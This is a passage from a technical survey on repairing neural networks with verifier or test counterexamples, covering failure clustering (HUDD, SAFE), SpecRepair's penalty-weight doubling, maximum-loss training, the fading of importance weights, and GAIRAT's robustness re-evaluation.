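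Clement and colleagues compared this approach with a loop that uses gradient search. They report shorter certification times on every benchmark and generally larger certified regions, with the greatest improvements on the more complex systems. The varied training set may explain only part of the improvement. Regardless of any effect on training, searching the whole space avoids some of the verifier calls wasted when a gradient search misses distant violations. One could separate the two effects by running the same wide search in both conditions and training on the same number of counterexamples, taken from a single box in one condition and from all the boxes in the other.

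## Grouping counterexamples by cause of failure

A network can fail for the same reason on two photographs of drivers that differ in almost every pixel, for instance because the angle of the head hides one eye in both. It can also fail on two very similar photographs for different reasons. Instead of spreading counterexamples apart, one can sort them into groups that seem to share a cause and then retrain on examples from every group.

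Most work on grouping counterexamples by cause comes from software testing for image networks. The testers usually have no specification beyond the right answer for each test image, so a counterexample is an image that the network gets wrong. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) describes a grouping method called HUDD, developed with a supplier of in-car sensors. One of the paper's networks classifies the gaze in a picture of an eye into eight directions, none of which is straight ahead. When the eye looks straight ahead, the network sometimes outputs "top centre" and sometimes "top left", so one cause produces different errors. Other images wrongly classified as "top centre" show a gaze close to the boundary with "top right", so the same error can also have different causes.

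No choice of counterexamples will fix the first problem, because the network needs a ninth output. Retraining on more boundary cases can help with the second.

### HUDD: grouping by relevant neurons

HUDD groups failures according to which neurons contributed to the network's answer. It starts with the score of the chosen answer and distributes that score backwards, layer by layer. If neuron $k$ has relevance $R_k$, neuron $i$ in the layer below receives

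$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i\, w_{ik}^+}{\sum_j a_j\, w_{jk}^+}\, R_k,$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation and $w_{ik}^+$ is the weight of its connection to $k$, with negative weights set to zero. If two neurons contribute 3 and 1 to an output with relevance 8, for example, they receive 6 and 2. The relevances of all the neurons in one layer form a heatmap.

HUDD computes heatmaps for every failing test image and rescales them to a common range. The distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their heatmaps. Each image starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. HUDD does this for every layer and keeps the layer with the tightest clusters. On five of the six networks that Fahmy and colleagues tested, this gave 14 to 20 clusters. The sixth, which locates points on a face, had 71 because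 they clustered its errors separately for each of seven parts of the face.

The failing test images stay out of the training set. Engineers instead collect a large pool of new, unlabelled images, and HUDD selects the ones that most resemble known failures, so that people have to label only those. The number selected for each cluster is

$$0.3 \times \text{test images} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{cluster's share of failures}.$$

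The network that detects drowsiness had 4,232 test images and an error rate of 12%, which gives about 152 new images. A cluster with a tenth of the failures would get about 15 of them. HUDD matches each new image to the cluster that contains the most similar failing image. It fills the quotas starting with the closest matches, and if a cluster is full, the image goes to the next closest cluster.

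HUDD then copies images at random until every cluster is as large as the largest, so that rare causes count as much as common ones. For the drowsiness network, this turned 160 selected images into 336. Retraining starts from the existing parameters and uses the original training data plus these images.

### SAFE: grouping by a separate network's features

HUDD needs access to the inside of the network, and its heatmaps are large, taking up about 79 gigabytes for the gaze network. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) avoids both problems with a method called SAFE. SAFE passes each failing image through VGG-16, a network trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, and records 512 numbers that describe the image. Principal component analysis then reduces these to 256.

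SAFE clusters images with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds densely populated regions. An image is a core point if it has a minimum number of neighbours within a set distance. Core points within that distance of each other belong to the same cluster, along with their neighbours. Any image that is not within that distance of a core point counts as noise and belongs to no cluster.

To select new images, SAFE assigns each one to the cluster with the nearest core point and picks those closest to a core point. It uses the same formula as HUDD for the total number of images to select, but each cluster's quota depends on how many images in the new pool fall into it. Attaoui and colleagues do not describe a step that balances the clusters afterwards.

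VGG-16 has no connection to the network under repair, so SAFE groups failures by how the images look, assuming that similar-looking failures have similar causes. This gives up HUDD's main idea but is much faster. Extracting features for the gaze network took about 3 minutes, compared with 65 minutes for the heatmaps.

### Accuracy after retraining

Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two baselines that used the same number of labels. Both baselines label a random sample of the new images. One retrains only on the sampled images that the network gets wrong, and the other retrains on the whole sample. Each baseline duplicates its images until it has as many as HUDD. The table shows accuracy on the test set, with baseline figures from the HUDD study. Five of the six networks use AlexNet, a design from 2012.

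| Task | Original | Random, failures only | Random, whole sample | HUDD | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 95.77% | 95.80% | 96.23% | 96.74% |
| Drowsiness | 88.03% | 91.65% | 92.33% | 94.41% | 96.29% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 66.73% | 66.30% | 68.13% | 69.58% |
| Face landmarks | 44.99% | 72.02% | 73.83% | 75.23% | 79.17% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 92.63% | 92.73% | 93.03% | 93.47% |
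| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 96.63% | 96.67% | 97.04% | 97.14% |

HUDD beat the better baseline on every task, but only by 0.3 to 2.1 points. SAFE beat HUDD by 0.1 to 3.9 points, and the difference was statistically significant on every task except eyeglasses.

Most of the improvement over the original networks evidently doesn't depend on grouping, since retraining on random images produced nearly all of it. On head pose, the random sample contained only about 13 failures on average, yet retraining on copies of them raised accuracy by almost 23 points. Much of that gain may come from training for longer, but neither study tested this by retraining a network on its original data alone.

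It is also unclear how much of HUDD's remaining lead comes from the clusters. Unlike the baselines, HUDD chooses images that resemble known failures, but it could do this without clusters by taking the new images closest to any failure. In the eyeglasses results, SAFE typically found two clusters and HUDD found 14, yet their accuracy was almost the same, which suggests that the exact grouping matters little there.

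The choice of test set may also favour HUDD and SAFE. Both methods used failures on the test set to select new images, and the retrained networks were then evaluated on the same set. These networks never trained on the test images, but the random baselines selected new images without using the test failures. HUDD and SAFE might have a smaller lead on fresh test images.

Attaoui and colleagues attribute SAFE's advantage over HUDD to its use of core points, which can follow clusters of any shape. They say HUDD selects images by the centres of its clusters, but according to the 2020 description, HUDD uses the nearest failing image and so can also follow any shape. On face landmarks, where SAFE's lead was largest, it also used more new images than HUDD (659 versus 502). The two methods differ in their features, clustering and selection rules, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference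 mattered.

### How much the clustering method matters

The same research group later compared 99 combinations of features, dimension reduction and clustering in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023). To know the true causes of failure, they took images that a network handled correctly and altered them until it failed, for example by blurring or darkening some and drawing masks or sunglasses on others. They counted a planted cause as found if at least 90% of the images in some cluster had that cause.

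They also looked at natural causes identifiable from the image simulator's settings, such as a gaze near the boundary between two directions. Here a cause only had to be the most common one in some cluster, so the two columns of results below are not comparable. The figures are averages for the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose networks.

| Features | Dimension reduction | Clustering | Planted causes found | Natural causes found |
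|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUDD heatmaps | PCA | DBSCAN | 25% | 86% |
| HUDD heatmaps | UMAP | DBSCAN | 96% | 91% |
| VGG-16 | none | DBSCAN | 58% | 62% |
| VGG-16 | UMAP | DBSCAN | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | UMAP | K-means | 100% | 51% |

SAFE reduces dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA). UMAP, an alternative, is designed to keep each point close to its original neighbours, which tends to produce compact, well-separated groups. Switching from PCA to UMAP raised the share of planted causes found with HUDD's heatmaps from 25% to 96%. K-means assigns each image to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. It did as well as DBSCAN on planted causes, which were all equally common, but found only half of the natural causes, whose frequencies varied widely.

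Heatmaps did worse than VGG-16-style features in most combinations. Attaoui and colleagues suggest this is because a heatmap mainly records which parts of an image influenced the network's answer. Blur affects the whole image, so two blurred faces may end up in different clusters if the network relied on the mouth in one and the eyes in the other. Fine-tuning the feature network on the task also made the clusters worse. The fine-tuning data contained none of the planted defects, and the network seems to have lost some general features that would have detected them.

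Rare causes were harder to find. In a further experiment with planted causes of varying frequency, VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN found every cause more common than the median (18% of the failing images) and 85% of the less common ones. K-means with features from ResNet-50, another general-purpose network, found 77% of the more common causes and 34% of the less common ones. No combination did well on causes that accounted for less than 5% of the failures.

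More clusters can cover more causes of failure, but they can also skew retraining toward causes that are split across several clusters. Across all six networks in this study, VGG-16 with UMAP and DBSCAN found 28 of the 29 planted causes but needed 174 clusters, about six per cause. The same features with K-means gave 24 clusters and found 20 causes. If engineers balance the clusters as HUDD does, a cause split into six clusters gets six times as many training examples as a cause with one.

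The 2023 study did not retrain any networks. It shows which methods recover known causes, but not whether better clusters lead to better repairs.

### Testing whether clusters are causes

Retraining on some of the failures in a cluster should fix the rest if they all have the same cause, and should help much less with other clusters if those have different causes. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) based an experiment on this idea in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*. They added 85% of a cluster to the original training data, retrained the network, and tested it on the remaining 15%. They did this for five random splits of each cluster.

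The clustering uses VGG-16 features, the image's true class, and the class the network predicted. Failures in a cluster therefore tend to share a true class. This complicates the experiment because retraining on many images of one class may simply make the network predict that class more often. It would then do better on the rest of the cluster even if the failures had different causes.

Small clusters also limit the experiment. Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran it on two networks that classify photographs of objects, whose failures formed 187 and 177 clusters averaging about 15 to 20 images each. Fifteen per cent of such a cluster is two or three images, too few for a reliable test, so they used only the ten largest clusters. They also deleted failures that belonged to no cluster, which made up 3% to 9% of the test failures across the networks they studied. The experiment can therefore provide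 evidence that the largest clusters correspond to real causes of failure, but it doesn't test rare causes.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment in their 2026 study of selection rules and also tested the retrained network on all the other clusters. They picked three clusters at random for each of four datasets. The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Rest of the trained cluster | Other clusters |
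|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 67 | 21 |
| Steering angles from road images | 87 | 19 |
| Android malware | 81 | 32 |
| Film reviews | 79 | 16 |

Retraining on one cluster also raised accuracy on the others, by 12 to 42 points in individual cases. When Zhang and colleagues write that the retrained network is "less accurate on other clusters", they mean less accurate than on the cluster used for retraining, not less accurate than the original network. In the three classification datasets, accuracy on the other clusters could hardly have fallen, because the clusters contain only inputs that the original network got wrong and its accuracy on them was therefore zero.

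This starting point also means that any retraining might have produced some of the gains. Retraining changes a few borderline answers, and when every answer starts out wrong, those changes can only help. Retraining on the original data alone would show how large this effect is. Retraining on the same number of randomly chosen failures would be a better control, since it would show how much the clustering adds.

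Zhang and colleagues conclude that each cluster represents a unique fault, and that retraining on one cluster fixes that cluster's fault but not the others. The gap between the columns does support the idea that the clusters reflect real differences between failures, but a gain of 16 to 32 points on the other clusters is too large to ignore. Suppose there are ten clusters of 100 failures each, and that retraining on one fixes 80% of that cluster and 20% of the rest. It then corrects 80 failures in the trained cluster and 180 in the others. The clusters apparently require overlapping fixes, even if each improves most from retraining on its own examples.

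The results also don't show that failures in a cluster share a cause beyond being similar. Training on an input usually helps with similar inputs, and the algorithm clustered these inputs because their features were alike. Similarity may be enough for choosing counterexamples. To check, one could retrain one copy of the network on a batch drawn from all the clusters and another on an equally large random batch, then test both on the same held-out failures.

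### Clustering a verifier's counterexamples

These results all come from tests on finite sets of inputs, mostly images, without a verifier to prove that a cause of failure is gone. The methods also need people to label new examples, which is why HUDD and SAFE try to select as few as possible. In formal repair, the specification determines which outputs are acceptable, so counterexamples need no labels. Engineers also wouldn't need a pool of new images, because they could start a falsifier from the members of a cluster to search for more violations nearby.

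A large cluster indicates a common failure if the counterexamples come from a test set that resembles the inputs the network will meet in use. But a verifier's counterexamples depend on the order in which it searches and how finely it divides the input set, so a large cluster may only show where it searched most finely. HUDD's quotas, which are proportional to cluster size, would then make little sense. Taking an equal number of counterexamples from each cluster, or the one with the largest violation in each, seems more reasonable.

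Clustering also needs enough counterexamples to form groups. In one of SAFE's runs on head pose, a core point needed nine images in its neighbourhood. An early-exit verifier that returns one counterexample per round would take many rounds to supply one such group, whereas a search of every region, like Hyperlyve's, could supply enough in a single round.

ACAS Xu networks take five numbers as input rather than an image, so VGG-16 would be no use for them. Engineers could instead group counterexamples by how the network's own neurons behave. Each hidden neuron either outputs zero (off) or passes its input on unchanged (on). Counting the neurons that are on for one counterexample and off for another gives a simple measure of how differently the network processes the two. Comparing their parameter gradients, which can also guide the choice of a varied batch, would be a more direct measure.

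A verifier would also make it less dangerous to miss a rare cause. When SAFE treats a few unusual failures as noise, it has no cluster to use for selecting similar images, and the defect may remain in the finished network. In a loop with a verifier, engineers could treat each of these failures as its own cluster. Even if they dropped these failures, the loop could not end in a proof while the defect remained, so the mistake would only add extra rounds. If counterexamples from one cluster kept appearing after repeated retraining, that would suggest a problem that retraining can't fix, like the missing ninth direction in the gaze network.

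## Weighting counterexamples in the training loss

HUDD copies images from small clusters, which adds no new information but makes rare failures count for more in retraining. Engineers can get the same effect by multiplying a counterexample's term in the loss by a penalty weight. In repair, this weight also sets how much the counterexample counts relative to the network's normal task. Retraining leaves the violation in place if the weight is too low and may damage behaviour that needed no repair if it is too high.

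### SpecRepair's doubling rule

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues find the weights by trial and error. Write $J(\theta)$ for the ordinary training loss and

$$v_i(\theta) = \max(0,\ -f(\mathrm{net}_\theta(x_i)))$$

for the violation size at counterexample $x_i$, which is zero once the network handles $x_i$ correctly. Retraining minimises

$$J(\theta) + \sum_i \mu_i\, v_i(\theta),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the penalty weight of $x_i$. Their 2021 algorithm has four steps:

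1. Give every counterexample on the list a weight of 1.
2. Check whether the network still gets any of them wrong. If not, stop and return the network.
3. Train the network on the loss above, starting from its current parameters.
4. Double the weight of every counterexample that the network still gets wrong, leave the other weights as they are, and return to step 2.

A violation of size 0.05 under ACAS Xu property 2 initially adds 0.05 to the loss. If it is still that size after three trainings, it adds 0.4. Each counterexample has its own weight, so one that is hard to fix can reach a weight of 16 while the others stay at 1.

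These four steps are the retraining half of one round. The next round returns to step 1 and resets every weight to 1, even for old counterexamples that had needed a higher weight.

The algorithm doesn't limit how many times a weight can double. If no parameters can fix all the counterexamples together, some weight keeps growing until time runs out, and after 20 doublings it exceeds a million. The same happens if small changes in the parameters don't change the size of a violation, because the gradient is then zero and increasing the weight leaves it at zero. Boetius and colleagues point out that gradient-based retraining cannot fix the counterexamples in their example of an endless loop, because the satisfaction function is flat there.

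### How large a weight has to be

Suppose the task is to minimise $\theta^2$ subject to $\theta \ge 1$. The best answer is $\theta = 1$. With a penalty of weight $m$, training minimises

$$\theta^2 + m \max(0,\ 1 - \theta).$$

The task loss pulls $\theta$ down with a force equal to its slope, $2\theta$. While $\theta$ is below 1, the penalty pushes it up with a constant force of $m$. If $m$ is below 2, the two forces balance at $\theta = m/2$. If $m$ is 2 or more, the penalty is stronger for every $\theta$ below 1 and vanishes at 1, so $\theta$ ends at exactly 1.

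With a starting weight of 1, the first training gives $\theta = 0.5$ and one doubling is enough, so there are two trainings in total. A starting weight of 1/16 requires five doublings and therefore six trainings.

A squared penalty, $m \max(0, 1-\theta)^2$, instead has a gradient that shrinks with the violation, and the total loss has its minimum at $\theta = m/(1+m)$, which is below 1 for every $m$.

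| Weight $m$ | $\theta$ with linear penalty | $\theta$ with squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 0.031 | 0.059 |
| 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.941 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.999 |

With a squared penalty, the doubling rule would therefore never stop, although the remaining violation would soon be tiny. Adding a safety margin $s$, so that the penalty applies until $\theta$ reaches $1 + s$, solves this by moving the balance to $m(1+s)/(1+m)$, which is at least 1 once $m$ is at least $1/s$. Starting from a weight of 1, a margin of 0.01 then takes seven doublings, and a margin of 0.0001 takes fourteen.

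SpecRepair uses the linear penalty, which in theory needs no margin. But gradient descent moves in steps and can hover just below the boundary, which may be why Boetius and colleagues added a margin of 0.0001.

In the same example, resetting the weights at the start of a new round can undo a fix. Suppose one round ends at $\theta = 1$ with a weight of 2, and the next begins with a weight of 1. The first training run of the new round moves $\theta$ back to 0.5, and the weight must double again to restore the fix. Keeping the old weights from round to round would avoid this.

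In practice, a weight of 1,000 can do more harm than a weight of 2, even though the table gives $\theta = 1$ for both. With a step size of 0.01 and a weight of 1,000, a single step of gradient descent moves $\theta$ from 0.99 to 10.97, and the task loss then takes about 120 steps to bring it back to 1. If training stops earlier, $\theta$ stays far from 1. A jump like this in a network could change much of its other behaviour. Training methods that rescale their steps, such as Adam, which Boetius and colleagues used for ACAS Xu, should reduce this problem.

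### Matching the starting weight to the violation

A low starting weight requires extra training runs, while a high one can overshoot. Boetius and colleagues lowered SpecRepair's starting weight from 1 to 1/16. They advise matching the starting weight to the size of the violations, but they give no formula for this and report no experiment that varies the weight.

This advice is hard to follow because a large violation can require either a higher or a lower weight. Suppose two versions of the example both start at $\theta = 0$ with a violation of size 10. The first requires $\theta \ge 10$. The task loss pulls with a force of 20 at $\theta = 10$, so the weight must reach 20. The second keeps the requirement $\theta \ge 1$ but multiplies the satisfaction function by ten. This also multiplies the penalty's push by ten, so a weight of 0.2 is enough. The required weights differ by a factor of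 100 even though the violations are the same size.

When properties have satisfaction functions on different scales, as ACAS Xu properties 1 and 2 do, it makes sense to rescale the functions before tuning any weights. Once the scales are comparable, a larger violation should probably get a larger starting weight, since the network has to change more to correct it.

The gradient of a squared penalty grows with the size of the violation, so an engineer can use this penalty to concentrate retraining on the worst violations without setting individual weights.

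### Copies act as weight

Three identical copies of a counterexample, each with a weight of 1, have the same effect as one copy with a weight of 3. In the example above, a weight of 3 exceeds the threshold of 2, so training reaches $\theta = 1$ without any doubling.

Near-copies of a counterexample move $\theta$ only part of the way to satisfying it. Suppose three counterexamples require $\theta$ to be at least 1, 0.98 and 0.95, each with a weight of 1. Their penalties push $\theta$ up with a combined force of 3 until it reaches 0.95, where the third penalty vanishes. The other two push with a force of 2, slightly more than the opposing force from the task loss, so $\theta$ rises to 0.98. Only the first counterexample is then still violated, and its weight of 1 is too small to raise $\theta$ further. Doubling that weight completes the repair.

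Choosing a batch of counterexamples also sets their weights, even unintentionally. SpecRepair adds up the penalties, so fifty counterexamples from one small region have about fifty times the influence on training of a single counterexample elsewhere. If there are fifty only because a verifier searched that region more finely, dividing each weight by the number of counterexamples in its cluster would remove the extra weight.

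Extra weight of this kind can also be useful. When Li and colleagues train on boxes, they split the ones that are hard to fix. If every box counts equally, a region split into 64 boxes has 64 times as many terms in the loss as an unsplit one. Splitting automatically raises the weight of difficult regions, much as SpecRepair's doubling does for single counterexamples.

### Penalties that stop and losses that keep pushing

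Image-model testers usually have the right answer for each counterexample. They can add it to the training data as an ordinary labelled example and train with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. For two classes, the cross-entropy is

$$\log(1 + e^{-u}),$$

where $u$ is the amount by which the right answer's score exceeds the wrong one's. This loss never reaches zero. Its push on $u$ is 0.5 when the scores are tied, 0.12 when the right answer leads by 2, and 0.007 when it leads by 5. A linear penalty on $u$ pushes with a force of 1 while the answer is wrong and stops as soon as it is right.

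The difference matters most when the weight is too high. In the example of minimising $\theta^2$, suppose we replace the penalty with cross-entropy and let $u = \theta - 1$. A weight of 4 brings $\theta$ to exactly 1, a weight of 8 to about 1.5, and a weight of 16 to about 2.1. With a linear penalty, any weight above the threshold gives the same answer, whereas with cross-entropy, each increase moves the network further from its normal task, even after the violation is gone. The extra distance may be useful as a safety margin, but the engineer has less control over its size.

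Relabelling can also impose a stricter requirement than the specification does. ACAS Xu property 2 is satisfied if any of the four turn advisories scores at least as high as "clear of conflict". Relabelling would mean choosing one of the four, and training would then push the network towards that advisory even where another would require a smaller change to the network.

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues provide indirect evidence about losses by comparing SpecRepair with DL2, a 2019 method that adds logical constraints to the training loss. They tried five settings of DL2's weight between 0.01 and 0.5, but DL2 repaired only three of the 36 ACAS Xu cases. They attribute this partly to DL2's built-in cross-entropy loss, which doesn't suit a network that has to reproduce scores. But when they replaced it with the task's own loss, DL2 repaired none, so the cross-entropy can't be the whole explanation.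 On an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, DL2 succeeded in all 100 cases and SpecRepair in 88, so doubling the weights is evidently not necessary for every repair.

Researchers who train Lyapunov functions usually have no labels and use penalties that fall to zero once the condition being trained is met. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) penalises a counterexample by the rate at which the function increases there, or by zero if it doesn't increase. It multiplies this penalty by a factor that the user sets in advance, and doesn't double the factor for counterexamples that survive retraining. A second term in the loss, with its own factor, keeps the function close to its earlier value at the resting point and close to 1 at the edge of the training domain. This term replaces the task loss, since it preserves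 the function's overall shape from the first training stage. As printed, the counterexample penalty has no safety margin, so it is zero for a function that stays level, although the Lyapunov condition requires a decrease.

### Average loss and maximum loss

Training usually minimises the average loss over all examples. This average can be low even when the network fails badly on a few examples, but a specification allows no failures. In *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) studied minimising the largest loss on any single example instead.

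If some setting of the parameters brings every loss to zero, minimizing the average loss and minimizing the maximum loss have the same solutions. But training only comes close to a solution, where the two objectives can differ a lot. Suppose each of 1,000 examples has a loss of 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. With nine wrong answers, the average is still below 0.01, but a single wrong answer is enough to raise the maximum to 1.

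In repair, the two objectives also need different weights, because the penalties compete with a task loss. Suppose a list contains 100 counterexamples and the network already handles 99 of them. If the loss averages the violations, the last one's penalty is divided by 100, so the weight needed in the $\theta^2$ example rises from 2 to 200. Reaching it from 1 takes eight doublings instead of one. If the loss uses only the largest violation, the weight needed stays at 2 however long the list is. Copies of a counterexample also have no effect, because they don't change the maximum. SpecRepair sums the violations, so the weight needed is still 2 when one violation remains, but copies increase the penalty.

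Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler list three reasons why people prefer to minimise the average loss rather than the maximum. The average suits training on a few examples at a time, since a random example gives an unbiased estimate of the average's gradient but not of the maximum's. Tiny further reductions in the training loss may not improve performance on new inputs. And a single mislabelled example can ruin a solution that minimises the maximum.

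Their solution to the first problem is a game in which one player trains the model and the other chooses examples on which the model does badly. Half the time, the second player picks an example uniformly at random. Otherwise it samples from a set of probabilities, raising each example's probability exponentially with the loss observed on it. Storing these probabilities in a tree of partial sums keeps this fast even with many examples. For linear classifiers that can fit all the data, the number of steps until every training example is classified correctly grows roughly with $m + C$, where $m$ is the number of examples and $C$ is the most mistakes the learner can make in total. Ordinary random sampling needs on the order of $m \times C$ steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 10,000 examples and a limit of 1,000 mistakes, the game takes 11,000 steps and random sampling takes ten million.

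SpecRepair's doubling is a cruder version of the same idea, because it also raises the weight of whatever remains wrong by a constant factor. The random half of the 2016 scheme would be a useful addition to repair. With 1,000 counterexamples on the list, each one keeps at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of being picked next, so training keeps revisiting counterexamples it has already fixed. The scheme's output suits repair less well, because it is a majority vote of several classifiers from different points in training, and a verifier would have to check them all together.

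Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler argue that the last few training errors matter when the data mix common and rare situations, because the average error can be low even if the network gets every rare example wrong. Under certain conditions, a network can learn the rare situation well from a few examples, provided it gets them right in training. The same reasoning supports giving extra weight to counterexamples from small clusters.

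Mislabelled examples are less of a concern in formal repair, which needs no labels. The closest equivalent is a counterexample that the network cannot satisfy together with the others. Using a maximum loss or doubling the counterexample's weight without limit would concentrate training on it.

### When weights stop mattering

With cross-entropy, the effect of a weight can disappear during long training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 photographs of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the networks favoured the class with more weight. After 1,000 passes through the data, networks trained with most of the weightings labelled about as many test images "dog" as an unweighted network did. Networks with different weights also agreed on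 individual images about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

A small example shows why. Put one training point at $-1$ and one, from the other class, at $+1$, with a boundary $b$ between them. The classifier's score is $s(x - b)$, where the scale $s$ measures how confident it is. When the answers are confidently right, cross-entropy is close to an exponential, so with a weight of $w$ on the right-hand point the loss is about

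$$w\,e^{-s(1-b)} + e^{-s(1+b)}.$$

For a given $s$, the best boundary is

$$b = -\frac{\ln w}{2s}.$$

A weight of 256 moves the boundary away from the heavier point by 0.55 when $s$ is 5, by 0.055 when $s$ is 50, and by 0.0055 when $s$ is 500. Once the classifier gets both points right, increasing $s$ always lowers the loss, so training keeps raising $s$ and the weight shifts the boundary less and less. The boundary therefore approaches the midpoint between the points, whatever their weights.

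For linear classifiers, this limit is the maximum-margin solution, the boundary farthest from its nearest points. *Thinking Inside the Ball* (2021) notes that finding it is equivalent to minimising the maximum of a set of linear losses. Long training on average cross-entropy therefore ends up solving a maximum-loss problem.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved how slowly this happens. For linear classifiers that can separate the data, the distance from the maximum-margin direction after $t$ training steps is at most proportional to

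$$\frac{\log n + D + M}{\gamma \log t},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\gamma$ is the margin, $M$ limits how extreme the weights can be, and $D$ measures how badly the weights match each example's importance in the final solution. The weights change the numerator but not the limit. Because $t$ appears only inside a logarithm, halving the bound takes a thousand steps to a million. Weights that favour the points nearest the boundary make $D$ small and speed up training, and in their small experiments such weights did help.

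The effect of the weights fades slowly during training, so they can still matter in practice. Engineers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes over the data, but Byrd and Lipton needed over 100 before its predictions settled under the more extreme weights. Some of the repairs by Boetius and colleagues were even shorter than typical BERT fine-tuning. Their MNIST retraining covered a tenth of a pass at a time.

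Some training choices also preserve part of the weights' effect. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, restores some of it, presumably because it limits the scale $s$. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also helped, though they could not explain why. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not help. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) warns that the strength of the restored effect depends on settings unrelated to the weights.

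Weights also have a lasting effect when the model can't satisfy every example. Xu and colleagues prove that weights permanently shift a linear classifier's solution on data it cannot separate. In the $\theta^2$ example, the task and the requirement conflict, so with a linear penalty of weight 1, $\theta$ stays at 0.5 however long training runs. The fading theory also assumes weights within fixed limits, while SpecRepair doubles its weights for as long as violations remain. Fading is therefore a minor concern for penalty-based repair.

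It could matter more for image classifiers retrained on labelled failures. A large network can often fit the original data and all the failures at once, so HUDD's copies might speed up the learning of rare failures without changing the result of long training. But Byrd and Lipton found that removing part of a class from the training data changed the network's predictions, and that giving the remaining examples more weight did not reverse this. A different counterexample from a rare cluster therefore probably helps more than another copy of an old one. The 2018 car-detector study changed its mixing ratios by adding different pictures, so its results reflect the new pictures as well as the weight.

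### Reweighted adversarial training

The best-documented case of a weighting rule that seemed to work and then failed a harder test comes from adversarial training, in which a gradient search alters each image slightly to maximize the network's loss and the network then trains on the altered images. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) proposed giving more weight to images that are easy to attack, on the grounds that they lie close to the boundary between classes. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) calls the method a typical example of its kind.

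The method, known as GAIRAT, counts the number of search steps $\kappa$, out of at most $K$, during which the network still gets the image right. The weight is

$$\omega = \frac{1 + \tanh\!\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2},$$

which training then rescales so that the weights average 1. With $\lambda = 0$ and ten steps, an image that the network misclassifies from the start has a weight of almost 1 before rescaling. One that holds out for three steps has 0.98, one that holds out for seven has 0.02, and one that survives all ten has about 0.00005. The rule thus nearly ignores images that the network already handles, much as a penalty that stops would. In the paper's tests with a mid-sized network, all weights stayed equal for the first 30 of 100 passes, because distance from the boundary means little before the network has learned a sensible one.

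The effect of the weights should fade less here. The paper shows that even large networks hardly reach zero error on the altered training images within 100 passes. They therefore still have to trade off errors on some examples against errors on others, and weights keep their effect as long as this trade-off remains.

In the first results on CIFAR-10, the best network from GAIRAT training had 57.81% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 51.96% for the best network from ordinary adversarial training. For the networks at the end of training, accuracy was 53.76% with GAIRAT and 46.73% with ordinary adversarial training. GAIRAT lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only about one percentage point.

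In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (March 2021), Hitaj, Masi and colleagues repeated the test with one change. They multiplied the network's scores by 10 before computing the gradient that the attack follows. This doesn't change which score is highest, so the network's answers stay the same, but it can strengthen a gradient that was too weak to guide the search.

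| Training | 20-step attack | Same attack, scores × 10 | Lowest accuracy, including a 200-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 46.73% | 52.61% | 46.08% |
| GAIRAT | 53.76% | 43.89% | 43.27% |

An attack gives only an upper bound on a network's robustness, so the lowest result counts. By that measure, GAIRAT went from seven points ahead to about three behind. The deficit is less certain than the loss of the lead, because it comes from comparing Hitaj and colleagues' result for a network they retrained with a figure from the original paper. They conclude that the weighting had partly masked the gradients, so the attack's search became less effective and found fewer errors. Running the attack for more steps barely helped. The GAIRAT paper acknowledges that the method does not perform equally well against all attacks.

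A repair loop that uses a gradient-based falsifier has the same problem. If the weights depend on how quickly the falsifier finds each violation, retraining may flatten the gradients the falsifier uses instead of removing the violations. A loop without a verifier would then stop too early. Engineers can guard against this by repeating the search with rescaled scores or with a gradient-free falsifier.

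## Effects on behaviour outside the specification

All inputs pass through the same parameters, so a change that fixes one counterexample also alters the network's outputs on other inputs. How far another output moves depends on the size of the violation and on how similarly the network processes the two inputs.

### How fixing one input changes another

A linear model multiplies an input $x$ by a list of weights $w$ and adds up the results, giving the output $w \cdot x$. Suppose the output at $x$ must rise by $v$. Any part of the weight change at right angles to $x$ has no effect on that output, so the smallest sufficient change points along $x$:

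$$\Delta = \frac{v\,x}{|x|^2}.$$

At another input $z$, the output then changes by

$$\Delta \cdot z = \frac{v\,(x \cdot z)}{|x|^2}.$$

With $v = 2$, $x = (1, 0)$ and $z = (0.5, 1)$, the weights change by $(2, 0)$ and the output at $z$ rises by 1. The output stays the same at $(0, 1)$ and falls by 1 at $(-0.5, 1)$.

A rise of 1 at $z$ helps if $z$ is another counterexample that needs a higher output. But if $z$ is an ordinary input whose correct answer leads by only 0.8, the same rise could make the answer wrong.

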